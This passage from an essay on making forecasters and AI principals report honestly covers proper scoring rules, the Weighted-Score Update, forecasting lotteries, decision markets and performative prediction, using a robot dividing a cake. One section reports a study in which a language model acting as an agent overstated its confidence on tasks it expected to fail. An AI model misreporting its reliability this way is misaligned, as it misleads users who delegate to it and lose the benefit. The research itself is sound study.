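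A multiplier based on the spherical score, another proper score, also rewards honest reports and lowers the factor from 4 to at most about 3.41. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that no deterministic algorithm of this type that rewards honesty can lower it to 2. There is no such gap if the learner is judged by the Brier score, because the standard algorithm already gives experts a reason to be honest.

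### An update that keeps the total fixed

These results assume that experts care about their weight before rescaling. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that experts care about their share of the total weight, because an expert's influence depends on its weight relative to the others.

Scoring experts by squared error is not enough to make them report honestly if they care about their share of the total weight. The learner divides each weight by the total, which depends on both the outcome and the expert's own report. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, one expert thinks an event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight and the first expert has more share to gain, so it should report more than 50%. With three experts and η = 0.5, its best report is about 53%.

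Their solution, the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), borrows from wagering mechanisms, in which people bet on their own forecasts and divide the pot according to accuracy. Each expert stakes a fraction η of its current share. After the outcome, the update compares each expert's loss with the average loss of the whole group, weighted by share. Experts who did better than average gain, and the others lose. If w_i is expert i's share and ℓ_i is its Brier loss, its new share is

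$$w_i' = w_i\Big(1 - \eta\big(\ell_i - \textstyle\sum_j w_j \ell_j\big)\Big)$$

The gains and losses cancel, so the new shares still add up to 1 and there is no total to divide by. With two experts, the formula simplifies to

$$w_1' = w_1 + \eta\, w_1 (1 - w_1)(\ell_2 - \ell_1)$$

Expert 1's report affects only ℓ_1, and the new share falls linearly as ℓ_1 rises. The expert therefore maximises its expected share by minimising its expected Brier loss, which means reporting its true belief. It does not need to know what the other expert will report. The same argument works for any number of experts and for any proper score that stays between 0 and 1.

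The stake η limits how much of its share an expert can lose in one round. With η = 1, an expert holding 10% of the weight could fall to 1% after a single bad forecast. Freeman and colleagues keep η at or below one half, so no expert can lose more than half its share in a round, whereas the likelihood rule has no such limit.

Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, pointed out that, conversely, any algorithm that makes honesty optimal and computes the new shares only from the current shares, the reports and the outcome must be a wagering mechanism. This mechanism must pay out exactly what the experts staked and never make a payment negative. A designer who wants honesty therefore has few algorithms of this kind to choose from.

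### How well the learner predicts

Researchers judge online learning algorithms by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Freeman and colleagues proved that the regret of WSU with K experts over T rounds is at most 2√(T ln K) if η = √(ln K / T). This is the best possible rate for general losses, even when the experts are known to be honest.

The proof uses the fact that no expert's share can exceed 1. The best expert's share grows whenever it beats the group average. If it kept beating the average by a wide margin, its share would eventually pass 1, so the margin has to be limited.

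Average regret per round shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but the guarantee is weak for short runs. With 100 experts and 267 rounds, the bound is about 0.26 per round. A forecaster who says 50% every time has a Brier loss of 0.25, so a bound of 0.26 guarantees almost nothing. With 26,700 rounds, the bound falls to 0.026.

Freeman and colleagues also tested WSU on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which the public forecast the 267 American football games in each season. In 2018–19, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast every game; in 2019–20, 375 of 15,140 did. The researchers drew ten random groups of each group size tested from those who forecast every game, and ran each algorithm 50 times per group. WSU had almost the same regret as the ordinary algorithm that multiplies weights by 1 − ηℓ. Hedge, which multiplies them by e^(−ηℓ) and does not guarantee honesty, did better than both.

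On these data, changing the ordinary algorithm to make honest reporting optimal reduced accuracy only slightly. The test did not measure whether people would report more honestly, because every algorithm received the same past forecasts. Some of those forecasts may already have been exaggerated, because the contest had a public leaderboard.

Low regret also means less for a shared AI than for a forecasting site, because it shows only that the weights end up on accurate forecasters. The AI's decisions can still be bad for the principals, as the cake example will show.

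### Hearing from one expert at a time

Sometimes the learner gets a forecast only from the expert it has chosen, for example because it has to pay for each one, so it can't measure how well the others would have done. Freeman and colleagues adapted WSU to this case by estimating the missing losses. Their version divides the chosen expert's loss by the probability of choosing that expert, so that it doesn't underestimate the losses of rarely chosen experts. It also occasionally picks an expert at random.

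Under this version, WSU-UX, experts who look one round ahead still do best by reporting honestly, but regret can grow in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T. If the number of rounds rises a thousandfold, regret rises a hundredfold at the first rate and about 32-fold at the second. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that, however WSU-UX is tuned, some sequence of losses makes its regret grow at the T^(2/3) rate.

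*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) showed that keeping honesty optimal does not require the higher regret of WSU-UX, as it once seemed it might. Subtracting a small correction from WSU-UX's loss estimates leaves honesty optimal and lowers regret to about √(KT ln K). The paper also presents another algorithm under which honesty is optimal, with regret of √(KT), the best rate available with honest experts.

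### Event lotteries

Many contests give one prize to whoever has the best total score. A proper scoring rule does not make people honest in such a contest, because they want to maximize their chance of coming first, not their expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the forecaster who believes 80% wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

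People do this in practice. In 2017, the data science site Kaggle ran a contest to forecast college basketball games. The winner said he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic contest can make honesty strictly optimal. A contest has a limited number of possible winners, while a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is to let chance decide the winner. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

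$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\big(\text{average Brier loss of the others} - \text{own Brier loss}\big)$$

A forecaster's chance of winning the lottery falls linearly as her own loss rises, so she maximises it by reporting honestly. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she can only win or lose and always prefers a higher chance of winning. In the two-person example, the cautious forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%. This gives her a reason to be honest, but the lottery hardly favours the better forecaster.

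With many events, the contest can hold one lottery per event, award a point to each winner and give the prize to whoever has the most points. A forecaster's report on one event affects only who wins that event's point, so honest reporting is still optimal. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

However, these lotteries can need a great many events to identify a good forecaster. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original analysis required around a million events to pick a nearly optimal forecaster out of 100. The paper proves that the number needed for n forecasters grows roughly as n log n. This is much better than the original n² log n, but still far worse than the log n that is enough when forecasters are honest. So many events are needed because luck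 plays a large role in each lottery. Even a perfect forecaster competing against 99 who are always completely wrong has only a 2% chance of winning each point, while each of the others has a chance of just under 1%. By comparison, the 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

### Experts who plan ahead

WSU makes honesty optimal for an expert who cares only about its share in the next round. Principals of a long-lived AI would care about later rounds too, and Freeman and colleagues found that honesty is then not always optimal under WSU. In their counterexample, an expert believes 70% in the first round and 60% in the second, while its rival reports 40% and then 0%. The expert can increase its expected final share by reporting 69.9% in the first round.

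The expert expects to beat its rival in the second round, and by the formula for two experts, its gain will be proportional to w(1 − w). That product is largest when w is one half, where the expert starts. It therefore moderates its first-round report so that its share moves less. With η = 0.5, the best first report is about 69.4%, which increases the expected final share by only about four millionths. But nobody has shown that the gain from such lies is always so small, and Freeman and colleagues left this question open.

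One response is to accept approximate honesty. Frongillo and colleagues studied Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. These algorithms give more weight to the experts with the best total scores, but include a penalty that prevents any single forecast from changing the weights much. An expert whose report is too far from its true belief could then always do strictly better with some other report, whatever the other experts do and however far ahead it looks. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, summarise the permitted distance as proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so over 10,000 rounds it would be on the order of one percentage point. The learner's regret still grows only as √T, even when measured against the best expert's true beliefs. Sadeghi and Fazel extended the approach to learners that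 choose several experts at once.

The likelihood rule is a case of Hedge, which multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ). If the loss ℓ is the log score and the step size η is 1, this factor is the probability the expert gave to the outcome. That step is very large, and the log score has no upper limit. Frongillo and colleagues' guarantee requires small steps and the Brier score, which has a maximum, so it does not cover the likelihood rule.

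Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, achieved exact honesty for experts who plan ahead. Their algorithm is a repeated event lottery in which the points are penalties. Before each round, it draws all the points afresh. For every past outcome, it picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, depending on the size of the expert's loss. It then chooses the expert with the fewest points for the round. Freeman and colleagues had proposed a similar algorithm that worked reasonably well in simulations, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

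| Algorithm | When honesty is optimal | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| WSU (Freeman and colleagues) | experts look one round ahead | √(T ln K) |
| WSU-UX, hearing one expert per round (Freeman and colleagues) | experts look one round ahead | T^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3) |
| Best algorithm hearing one expert per round (Zimmert and Marinov) | experts look one round ahead | √(KT) |
| Hedge with small steps (Frongillo and colleagues) | approximately, however far experts look ahead | √(T ln K) |
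| Repeated lottery (Komiyama and colleagues) | exactly, however far experts look ahead, if they treat rounds as independent | √(KT) log T |

The repeated lottery's regret grows with √K, while Hedge's grows with √(ln K). The difference hardly matters for two principals, but for 100, √K is 10 and √(ln K) is about 2. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that this faster growth is unavoidable for every exactly honest algorithm of this kind, but they have not proved it.

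The independence assumption is more troubling for a shared AI. Each expert must believe that the outcome and the other experts' reports in one round reveal nothing about later rounds. Komiyama and colleagues explain what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose an expert thinks that a rival who does badly in the first round will do badly in every round. The expert can then lose to this rival only if the rival starts well, so it should choose its first report as if it knew the rival would start well. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, a 2023 paper, notes that event lotteries lose their guarantee for the same reason and turns to Frongillo and colleagues' approach instead.

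A principal's prior will often violate this assumption. Someone who is unsure whether the ice in FrozenLake is slippery would treat the first slip as evidence about all the later moves. The likelihood rule handles such beliefs because it uses a prior over whole sequences of observations.

### Reputation without a scoring rule

Concern for reputation is not always enough to keep principals honest, even when they know they will be judged repeatedly. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) examined a case where it falls short in *The Confidence Game*. In each of two rounds, an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user decides whether to delegate the task to it. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user learns how well the agent did only if she delegated.

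Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed the agent was always honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail, and its reputation would not suffer. A loss of reputation matters only if it takes the agent below the level at which she stops delegating, so an agent well above that level can overstate its confidence without consequence.

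Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence in 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, averaged over 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on present fees. They calculated that a user who believed these reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent misreported could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

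The game has no scoring rule, so it is not evidence against WSU, but it shows how a yes-or-no decision changes what a forecaster wants. The agent gains from a better reputation only if that reputation changes the user's decision, and Alice is in a similar position with the robot.

### The cake with score-based weights

Suppose the robot uses WSU with Brier losses and η = 1, and Alice and Bob start with half the weight each. After the robot sees the cake, Alice's weight is 0.5 + 0.25 × (Bob's loss − Alice's loss). The robot still halves the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. These figures are original calculations.

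If both are honest and the cake is red, Alice's loss is 0.01 and Bob's is 0.81, so her share rises to 70% and she gets the cake. If the cake is green, her share falls to 30% and Bob gets it. Each expects 27, the same as under the likelihood rule. The next table shows what happens if Alice changes her report and Bob remains honest.

| Alice's reported chance of red | Her share if red | Her share if green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
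|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 70.0% | 30.0% | 27 | 27 |
| 75% | 68.7% | 36.2% | 29 | 18 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 44.0% | 20 | 20 |

Reporting 75% lowers Alice's expected share from 66.0% to 65.4%, so WSU does penalise the lie. But she values weight only for the cake it gets her. A slightly smaller share after a red cake still gets her the whole cake, while a slightly larger share after a green one gets her half instead of nothing. Any report between about 62% and 82% has the same effect. Under the likelihood rule, she had to report below 55% to gain the same 2 units, so the proper score lets her gain them with a smaller lie.

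Bob has the same incentive. If both report 75% for their own colour, neither share passes 2/3, the robot always halves the cake, and each gets 20. Neither can then do better by changing only their own report. The principals therefore face a prisoner's dilemma again, as they did under the likelihood rule.

Under WSU, the robot also misses some worthwhile bets when everyone is honest. If Alice and Bob are each 75% sure of their own colour, betting the whole cake is worth 22.5 to each, more than halving it. The robot makes this bet under the likelihood rule. Under WSU, the winner's share would reach only 62.5%, so the robot halves the cake. With equal starting weights, betting beats halving once both principals are more than two-thirds sure, but under WSU the robot bets only if they are more than five-sixths sure, and even then only if the stake, η, is large. With η at one half, the most that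 Freeman and colleagues allow, no single cake could move either share past two-thirds.

### Choosing whom to serve by lottery

Alice would be honest if her utility were linear in her weight. The robot can arrange this by drawing one principal at random, with probabilities equal to their shares, and giving that principal the whole cake. Alice's expected utility is then 30 times her expected share, and under WSU she maximises her expected share by being honest.

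With the WSU shares, though, she expects only 30 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 19.8. Bob expects the same. Both would be slightly better off if the robot ignored their forecasts and cut the cake in half.

The result depends on how strongly the lottery responds to accuracy. Witkowski and colleagues' formula for two forecasters gives Alice a winning chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × (Bob's loss − her loss), which responds twice as strongly as the WSU share. With this formula, she wins 90% of the time after a red cake and 10% after a green one. Honesty is still optimal and is now worth 24.6 to each principal. The table compares the options when both principals are honest and equally sure of their own colours.

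| Each principal's confidence | Halve the cake | Bet the whole cake | Lottery with WSU shares | Lottery with event-lottery chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 18 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| 75% | 20 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| 90% | 20 | 27 | 19.8 | 24.6 |
| 99% | 20 | 29.7 | 22.2 | 29.4 |

Some of the remaining gap comes from the Brier score. Suppose a principal's loss is instead 0 if they put more than 50% on the right colour and 1 if they didn't. This score is proper, but not strictly proper. With this score, the event-lottery formula always gives the cake to whoever was right when Alice and Bob back different colours, so they get 27 each. Mixing in a little of the Brier score would make honesty strictly optimal while barely reducing what they get.

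The lottery rules out halving the cake, whichever score is used. If Alice and Bob make the same forecast, the lottery becomes a coin toss for the whole cake, which is worth 15 to each of them, while half the cake is worth 20. The robot cannot halve the cake whenever the reports are similar, because the principals would then choose their reports with that threshold in mind. The lottery therefore loses the most value when principals mostly agree, or when they value a compromise much more than an even chance of getting everything.

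It also assumes that being served is worth the same to a principal whatever happens. Suppose Alice believes the cake is 90% likely to be red, but a whole cake is worth 30 to her if it is green and only 10 if it is red. She would then care more about winning the lottery when the cake is green. With Brier losses, she would maximise her expected utility by reporting 75% red, even though honestly reporting 90% would give her the highest chance of being served.

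## Forecasts about actions the AI does not take

The scoring methods in the last section assume that the AI eventually compares every forecast with an outcome. But the AI observes only what follows the action it takes. A principal can therefore talk the AI out of an action with a false forecast that nobody will check. The best-known remedy is for the AI to take every available action with some probability, including those that look worst. Other methods avoid this randomization, but they need things that an AI with several principals may lack, such as independent evidence or money to compensate the losers.

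### A lie that costs no weight

The AI uses each principal's beliefs both to update that principal's weight and to judge which actions would benefit that principal. If a principal's lie about an action leads the AI to avoid that action, the lie never affects the principal's weight.

Alice can exploit this without lying about the cake's colour. Suppose a kitchen fire would be worth −1,000 to her, and she claims that carrying the whole cake to Bob has a 10% chance of starting one. She knows that there is no such risk. Otherwise both principals are honest, and they start with equal weights. If the cake is green, Alice has 10% of the weight and Bob has 90%. Without her claim, giving Bob the cake would score 0.9 × 30 = 27, and halving it would score 20. With her claim, the robot calculates that Alice expects −100 if Bob gets the cake. That option now scores 27 − 10 = 17, so the robot halves the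 cake. Alice still gets the whole cake if it is red. She expects 29 and Bob expects 18, the same as when she hid her confidence in red. (Figures without a named source are again original calculations.)

Bob can insist there is no risk, but this makes no difference, because the AI judges Alice's prospects by her own beliefs. Unlike her lie about the colour, which lost her some weight with each cake, this lie loses her none. Even if the robot did give Bob a whole cake and no fire started, the likelihood rule would only multiply her weight by 0.9.

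Weighted-Score Update (WSU), the proper update from the last section, makes the lie easier. With η = 1, Alice holds 30% of the weight after a green cake, and giving Bob the cake beats halving it by only 21 to 20, so she can change the decision by claiming a 0.4% risk of fire. Bob can make the same claim about carrying the cake to Alice. If both lie, the robot halves every cake and each gets 20, so they are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

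### Steering the AI towards predictable actions

Even a forecaster who does not care what the AI does can have a reason to lie. Suppose the AI asks her how likely actions A and B are to succeed, takes the one with the higher reported chance, and gives her a Brier penalty only for her forecast about that action. She knows A would succeed 60% of the time and B 10%. If she is honest, the AI takes A and her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she says A has a 5% chance and is honest about B, the AI takes B, her expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the AI's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%.

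The Brier score gives her the right incentive for either action considered alone, but an honest forecaster's expected penalty also depends on which action the AI takes. For an action with a true chance q of success, the expected penalty is q(1 − q). She therefore prefers whichever action is easiest to predict, even one that is certain to fail, since its expected penalty is zero. The log score has the same defect, with expected penalties of 0.673 for A and 0.325 for B.

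When there are several experts, they can face a different temptation, which is to manipulate the forecasts for actions that will not be taken. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts take turns revising a public forecast for each action, and the decision-maker takes the action with the best final forecast. Each expert earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. Hanson suggested voiding the forecasts for actions not taken, so, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, experts lose nothing by manipulating them.

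Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that experts can profit from this. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he says so, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he left the wind forecast unchanged. If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which he considers the worse investment. His change to the solar forecast is then scored, and he expects to earn 2/9 under the paper's version of the Brier score, in which higher is better.

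Two principals under the likelihood rule are in a similar position. The log of the ratio of their weights changes by the difference between their log scores. A principal that wants to raise its weight relative to the other's therefore prefers actions it thinks the other is badly wrong about, whether or not those actions are good.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honesty optimal in a decision market where the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended this to any market where some action can have zero probability of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will certainly not take, any given report earns both the same expected score. The best report for one is therefore also the best for the other, but it cannot be honest for both.

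### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues also proved that honesty can be optimal if every action has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker draws an action at random, taking action a with probability φ(a), and divides the score for that action's forecast by φ(a). Let L_a be the penalty the expert expects for her forecast about action a if the decision-maker takes it. Her expected penalty overall is then

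$$\sum_a \varphi(a)\,\frac{L_a}{\varphi(a)} = \sum_a L_a$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total score as if the decision-maker could test every action. She can still change which action is likely, but this no longer changes her expected score. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be graded.

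Suppose the AI takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The forecaster who knows the true chances of A and B now expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 if she is honest. If she reports 5% for A, her expected penalty rises to 0.63, because the error adds to it even though the AI rarely takes A.

To keep the forecaster honest, the AI must accept sometimes taking B. It can take B less often, but then the penalties become more extreme. The forecaster in the table is honest, so her expected penalty is 0.33 in every row.

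| Chance of taking B | AI's chance of success | Her penalty if the AI takes B and it succeeds | Standard deviation of her penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 55% | 8.1 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 81 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 810 | 8.1 |

If the decision-maker pays experts in money, its budget limits how rarely it can take an action. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues calculate each action's minimum chance by dividing the largest payment it could require, before scaling, by the budget. If the largest payment is 1 for every action and the budget is 20, each action needs at least a 5% chance, so no rule of this kind works for more than 20 actions. With fewer than 20, the decision-maker can give all the remaining probability to the action it prefers.

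Priority weights are even more constraining, because they can't fall below zero. If the AI uses WSU and divides the losses by φ(a), the stake η can't exceed the smallest φ(a) if no share is to risk becoming negative. If the rarest action has a 1% chance, a principal holding half the weight could gain at most a quarter of a percentage point when the AI took its usual action, and would need about 70 such wins in a row to reach two-thirds. But a single draw of the rare action could move its share by 25 percentage points, so influence would depend heavily on a few random draws.

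Scaling the log score does not suit the likelihood rule either, because dividing the score by φ(a) raises the multiplier to the power 1/φ(a). If the AI had a 10% chance of taking an action and the principals' forecasts differed by a factor of nine, their relative weights would change by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The theorem requires a factor of nine, so the scaled rule would no longer be ex ante Pareto optimal in general.

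The AI must also be willing to take actions that a principal has honestly warned against. If Alice's warning about the fire were true, a 1% chance of ignoring it would reduce her expected utility by one unit per cake. The AI could exclude dangerous actions from the draw, but it would have to decide which ones are dangerous. If it relied on the principals' forecasts to decide, Alice could get an action excluded by calling it dangerous, and her claim would again go untested.

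Random choice also requires experts to trust that every action has a real chance of being chosen, though they do not need to know the probabilities in advance. A manager choosing between two software developers would have to risk hiring the slower one, and Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". A program could be built to choose at random, but the principals would need some way to check that it did.

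### Forecasters who care about the decision

Random choice makes honesty optimal for experts who care only about their scores, but principals care about what the AI does. Under the scaled Brier score, Alice's false claim of a 10% fire risk would raise her expected penalty by only 0.01. She might well accept that increase to get more cake.

Boutilier (2011) studied this conflict of interest in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In his example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would get a small kickback from the rental. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 40%, and the mayor will rent the hall if she says at least 50%. Saying 50% raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.25, so a kickback worth more than 0.01 on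 the same scale is enough to make her lie.

Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster according to a proper scoring rule, then deduct whatever she gains from the decision. The deduction cancels her gain, leaving only the proper score. He proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. The mayor only has to promise to make the right deduction for whatever she decides, and does not have to reveal how she will use the forecast.

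To calculate the deduction, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster would gain from each decision in each kind of weather. If she knows each value only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if she always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. With the Brier score and δ = 0.01, the forecaster could still lie by up to ten percentage points. But a small lie changes the decision only when the forecast is close to the mayor's threshold, where she has little preference between the park and the hall. Boutilier uses this fact to limit her loss as well.

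The mayor may also have to pay the forecaster to take part, because a forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway might prefer to say nothing and keep the kickback. To ensure that the forecaster takes part whatever they expect, the payment may have to be as large as the difference between what they would gain from the mayor's most and least favourable decisions for them. With several forecasters, Boutilier found no way to avoid a total subsidy that grows in proportion to their number.

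Removing Alice's and Bob's interest in what the robot does would take large payments. One of Boutilier's rules pays an expert the difference between what her favourite decision would have given her and what she actually got. If the robot halved the cake, it would owe each of them 10. If it gave Alice everything, it would owe Bob 30. Each would always end up with the equivalent of a whole cake, so neither would gain by lying, and adding a small proper score would make honesty strictly better. But someone outside the arrangement would have to supply between 20 and 30 units per cake. The robot could not pay in priority weight, because the principals value weight only if they care what the robot does, and the payments are meant to stop them caring.

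The robot would also have to know how much each of them values the cake. If it asked, they would have a reason to exaggerate, since a higher stated value would bring a larger payment.

In Boutilier's model, the forecast is about an event that the decision doesn't affect, so the mayor learns whether it rained even if she rented the hall. Alice's claim about the fire is about what would happen if the robot took a particular action, so compensation alone would leave it untested if the robot did something else. The AI could combine the two remedies by choosing its action at random, dividing the proper score by φ(a) and deducting the principal's benefit from the action taken. Honesty would then be optimal, but the AI would face the drawbacks of both remedies. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves a general theorem that covers both kinds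 of rule.

### Testing forecasts against other evidence

The AI would not have to choose at random if it could test a forecast without taking the action. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose testing forecasts against a signal that the decision-maker already has, such as early evidence about a new product. Experts forecast the signal instead of the final outcome. The decision-maker scores their forecasts against the signal, so her choice of action does not affect their scores. She works out what the forecasts imply about each action and takes the best one.

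In their simulations, a signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who thinks that A has a 60% chance of success should therefore forecast a positive signal with probability 53.3%. To make the AI believe that A has a 5% chance, she has to forecast 35%. This raises her expected Brier penalty by 0.034, whereas the same lie would raise it by 0.303 if the AI could test it against the outcome. A noisy signal therefore reduces the penalty for lying, though the AI can offset this by increasing the scores. In the simulations, learning agents trained with this method performed about as well as a statistical model that had all their information.

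A decision-maker without a signal could obtain one by offering an adviser a share of her profit, or by asking two people for their signals and rewarding them for agreeing. But the adviser or the two people must not collude with the forecasters. Suitable people may be hard to find if everyone with relevant information is a principal who cares about the decision.

The method also depends on how the signal relates to the outcome. If the AI used a simulation to test Alice's warning, she could predict that the simulation would show no fire and say that it leaves out the real danger. Her forecast of the signal would then be accurate, and the result would not discredit her warning. The AI could reject her excuse only if it had its own view of how reliable the simulation is, but under the theorem it must judge her prospects by her beliefs.

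Markets that pay participants without observing an outcome do not solve this problem for principals with different priors. Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* that such markets are truthful only if the participants share a prior.

### Moving the risk to someone else

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) keeps the random choice but changes who bears the risk. Traders buy securities that each pay 1/φ(a) if the decision-maker takes action a and a stated outcome follows, where φ(a) is the probability of taking a. If that probability is 1%, the security pays 100. If traders can only buy, they cannot lose more than they paid.

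The market's creator cannot know its worst possible loss in advance, because traders can buy any number of securities on an unlikely action. Outside insurers could take on some of this risk in exchange for payments from the market. A shared AI has no obvious counterpart to the creator or the insurers, because the principals' weights must add up to 1, so one principal can gain a lot of weight only if the others can lose it.

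### Paying experts with shares in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random choice by having the decision-maker always follow an expert's recommendation. The expert also states how much utility the decision-maker should expect. To make the expert recommend the best action, the decision-maker gives or sells him shares that pay in proportion to the utility she actually receives.

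In a simple version, the expert reports an expected utility m, the decision-maker receives utility y, and the expert earns my − m²/2. This is like buying m shares at a price that starts at zero and rises to m. If the true expected utility is μ, he expects to earn mμ − m²/2, which is highest when m equals μ. His expected earnings are then μ²/2, so he also wants to recommend the action with the highest μ. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. He earns 0.18 on average if he recommends A and 0.005 if he recommends B. The earlier forecaster preferred B because it was easier to predict, and this scheme removes that incentive.

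However, the AI learns much less than it would from a full set of forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from forecasts of evidence that does not depend on the action, a scheme of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected utility. The likelihood rule needs the probabilities of particular outcomes, but if the decision-maker also rewarded the expert for getting those right, the expert would again have a reason to recommend the action whose outcome is easiest to predict.

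Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend the method to several experts, provided that the experts share a prior and none of them profits when the decision-maker does badly. These conditions are hard for principals to meet. Alice and Bob, for example, have different priors, and each wants cake that would otherwise go to the other.

Giving them shares in each other's utility would remove that conflict, but also their reason to bet. Suppose Alice received payments equal to Bob's utility in addition to her own utility. She would expect the bet on the cake's colour to give her 27 and Bob 3, a total of 30, while halving the cake would give a total of 40. Bob, with the same kind of share, would also prefer halving the cake, based on his own beliefs. Both would then have a reason to misreport their priors so that the robot always halved the cake.

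## Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one. If health officials forecast a wave of infections, people may stay at home and prevent it. Researchers call such forecasts performative. A shared AI could make a principal's forecast performative by publishing it or acting on it.

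Proper scoring rules make honesty optimal only if the forecast does not change the event's probability. Otherwise, a forecaster can improve her score by making the event easier to predict, and her best-scoring forecast usually misstates that probability. Several remedies work for forecasters who care only about accuracy and agree on the facts, but principals usually meet neither condition.

### The difference between accuracy and a good score

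Suppose the baker hears Alice's forecast before he colours the cake. If she reports a probability q of red, the chance of red becomes 0.3 + 0.5q. A forecast is a fixed point if it is accurate once its own effect is counted. Here that requires q = 0.3 + 0.5q, so the only fixed point is 60%. (Figures without a named source are again original calculations.)

| Alice's reported chance of red | Actual chance of red | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
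|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.714 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 82% | 71% | 0.218 | 0.638 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | infinite |

Alice gets her best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by claiming certainty, even though the cake then has a 20% chance of being green. Reporting 100% instead of 60% adds 0.04 for the gap between her report and the actual chance, but it also makes the colour easier to predict, which lowers the rest of her expected score from 0.24 to 0.16. Although the Brier score is strictly proper, her false forecast scores better than the accurate one because it influences the outcome.

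The log score penalises false certainty heavily enough to deter it, but still favours a report of about 82%. Under the likelihood rule, a principal that cares about the expected logarithm of its own weight has the same incentive, even though it would otherwise report honestly.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule has this problem for some events, even when there is only one fixed point. When an event's probability responds smoothly to the forecast, an accurate report between 0% and 100% gets the best score only by coincidence.

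They also derived an upper limit on how inaccurate the best report can be. Let L be the most that the event's probability can change per unit of change in the report, which is 0.5 in the baker example. Under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most L times the report's distance from 50%. That distance is at most 50 percentage points, so the gap in this example can be at most 25 points, and it is actually 20. Under the log score, their limit is about 11 points, which matches the actual gap.

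For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows an upper limit on L can make the gap as small as desired by using scoring rules whose penalties for error rise exponentially with the reported probability. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and such rules can also bring the best report as close to it as desired. In the baker example, one such rule leads Alice to report 62%, which makes the actual chance 61%.

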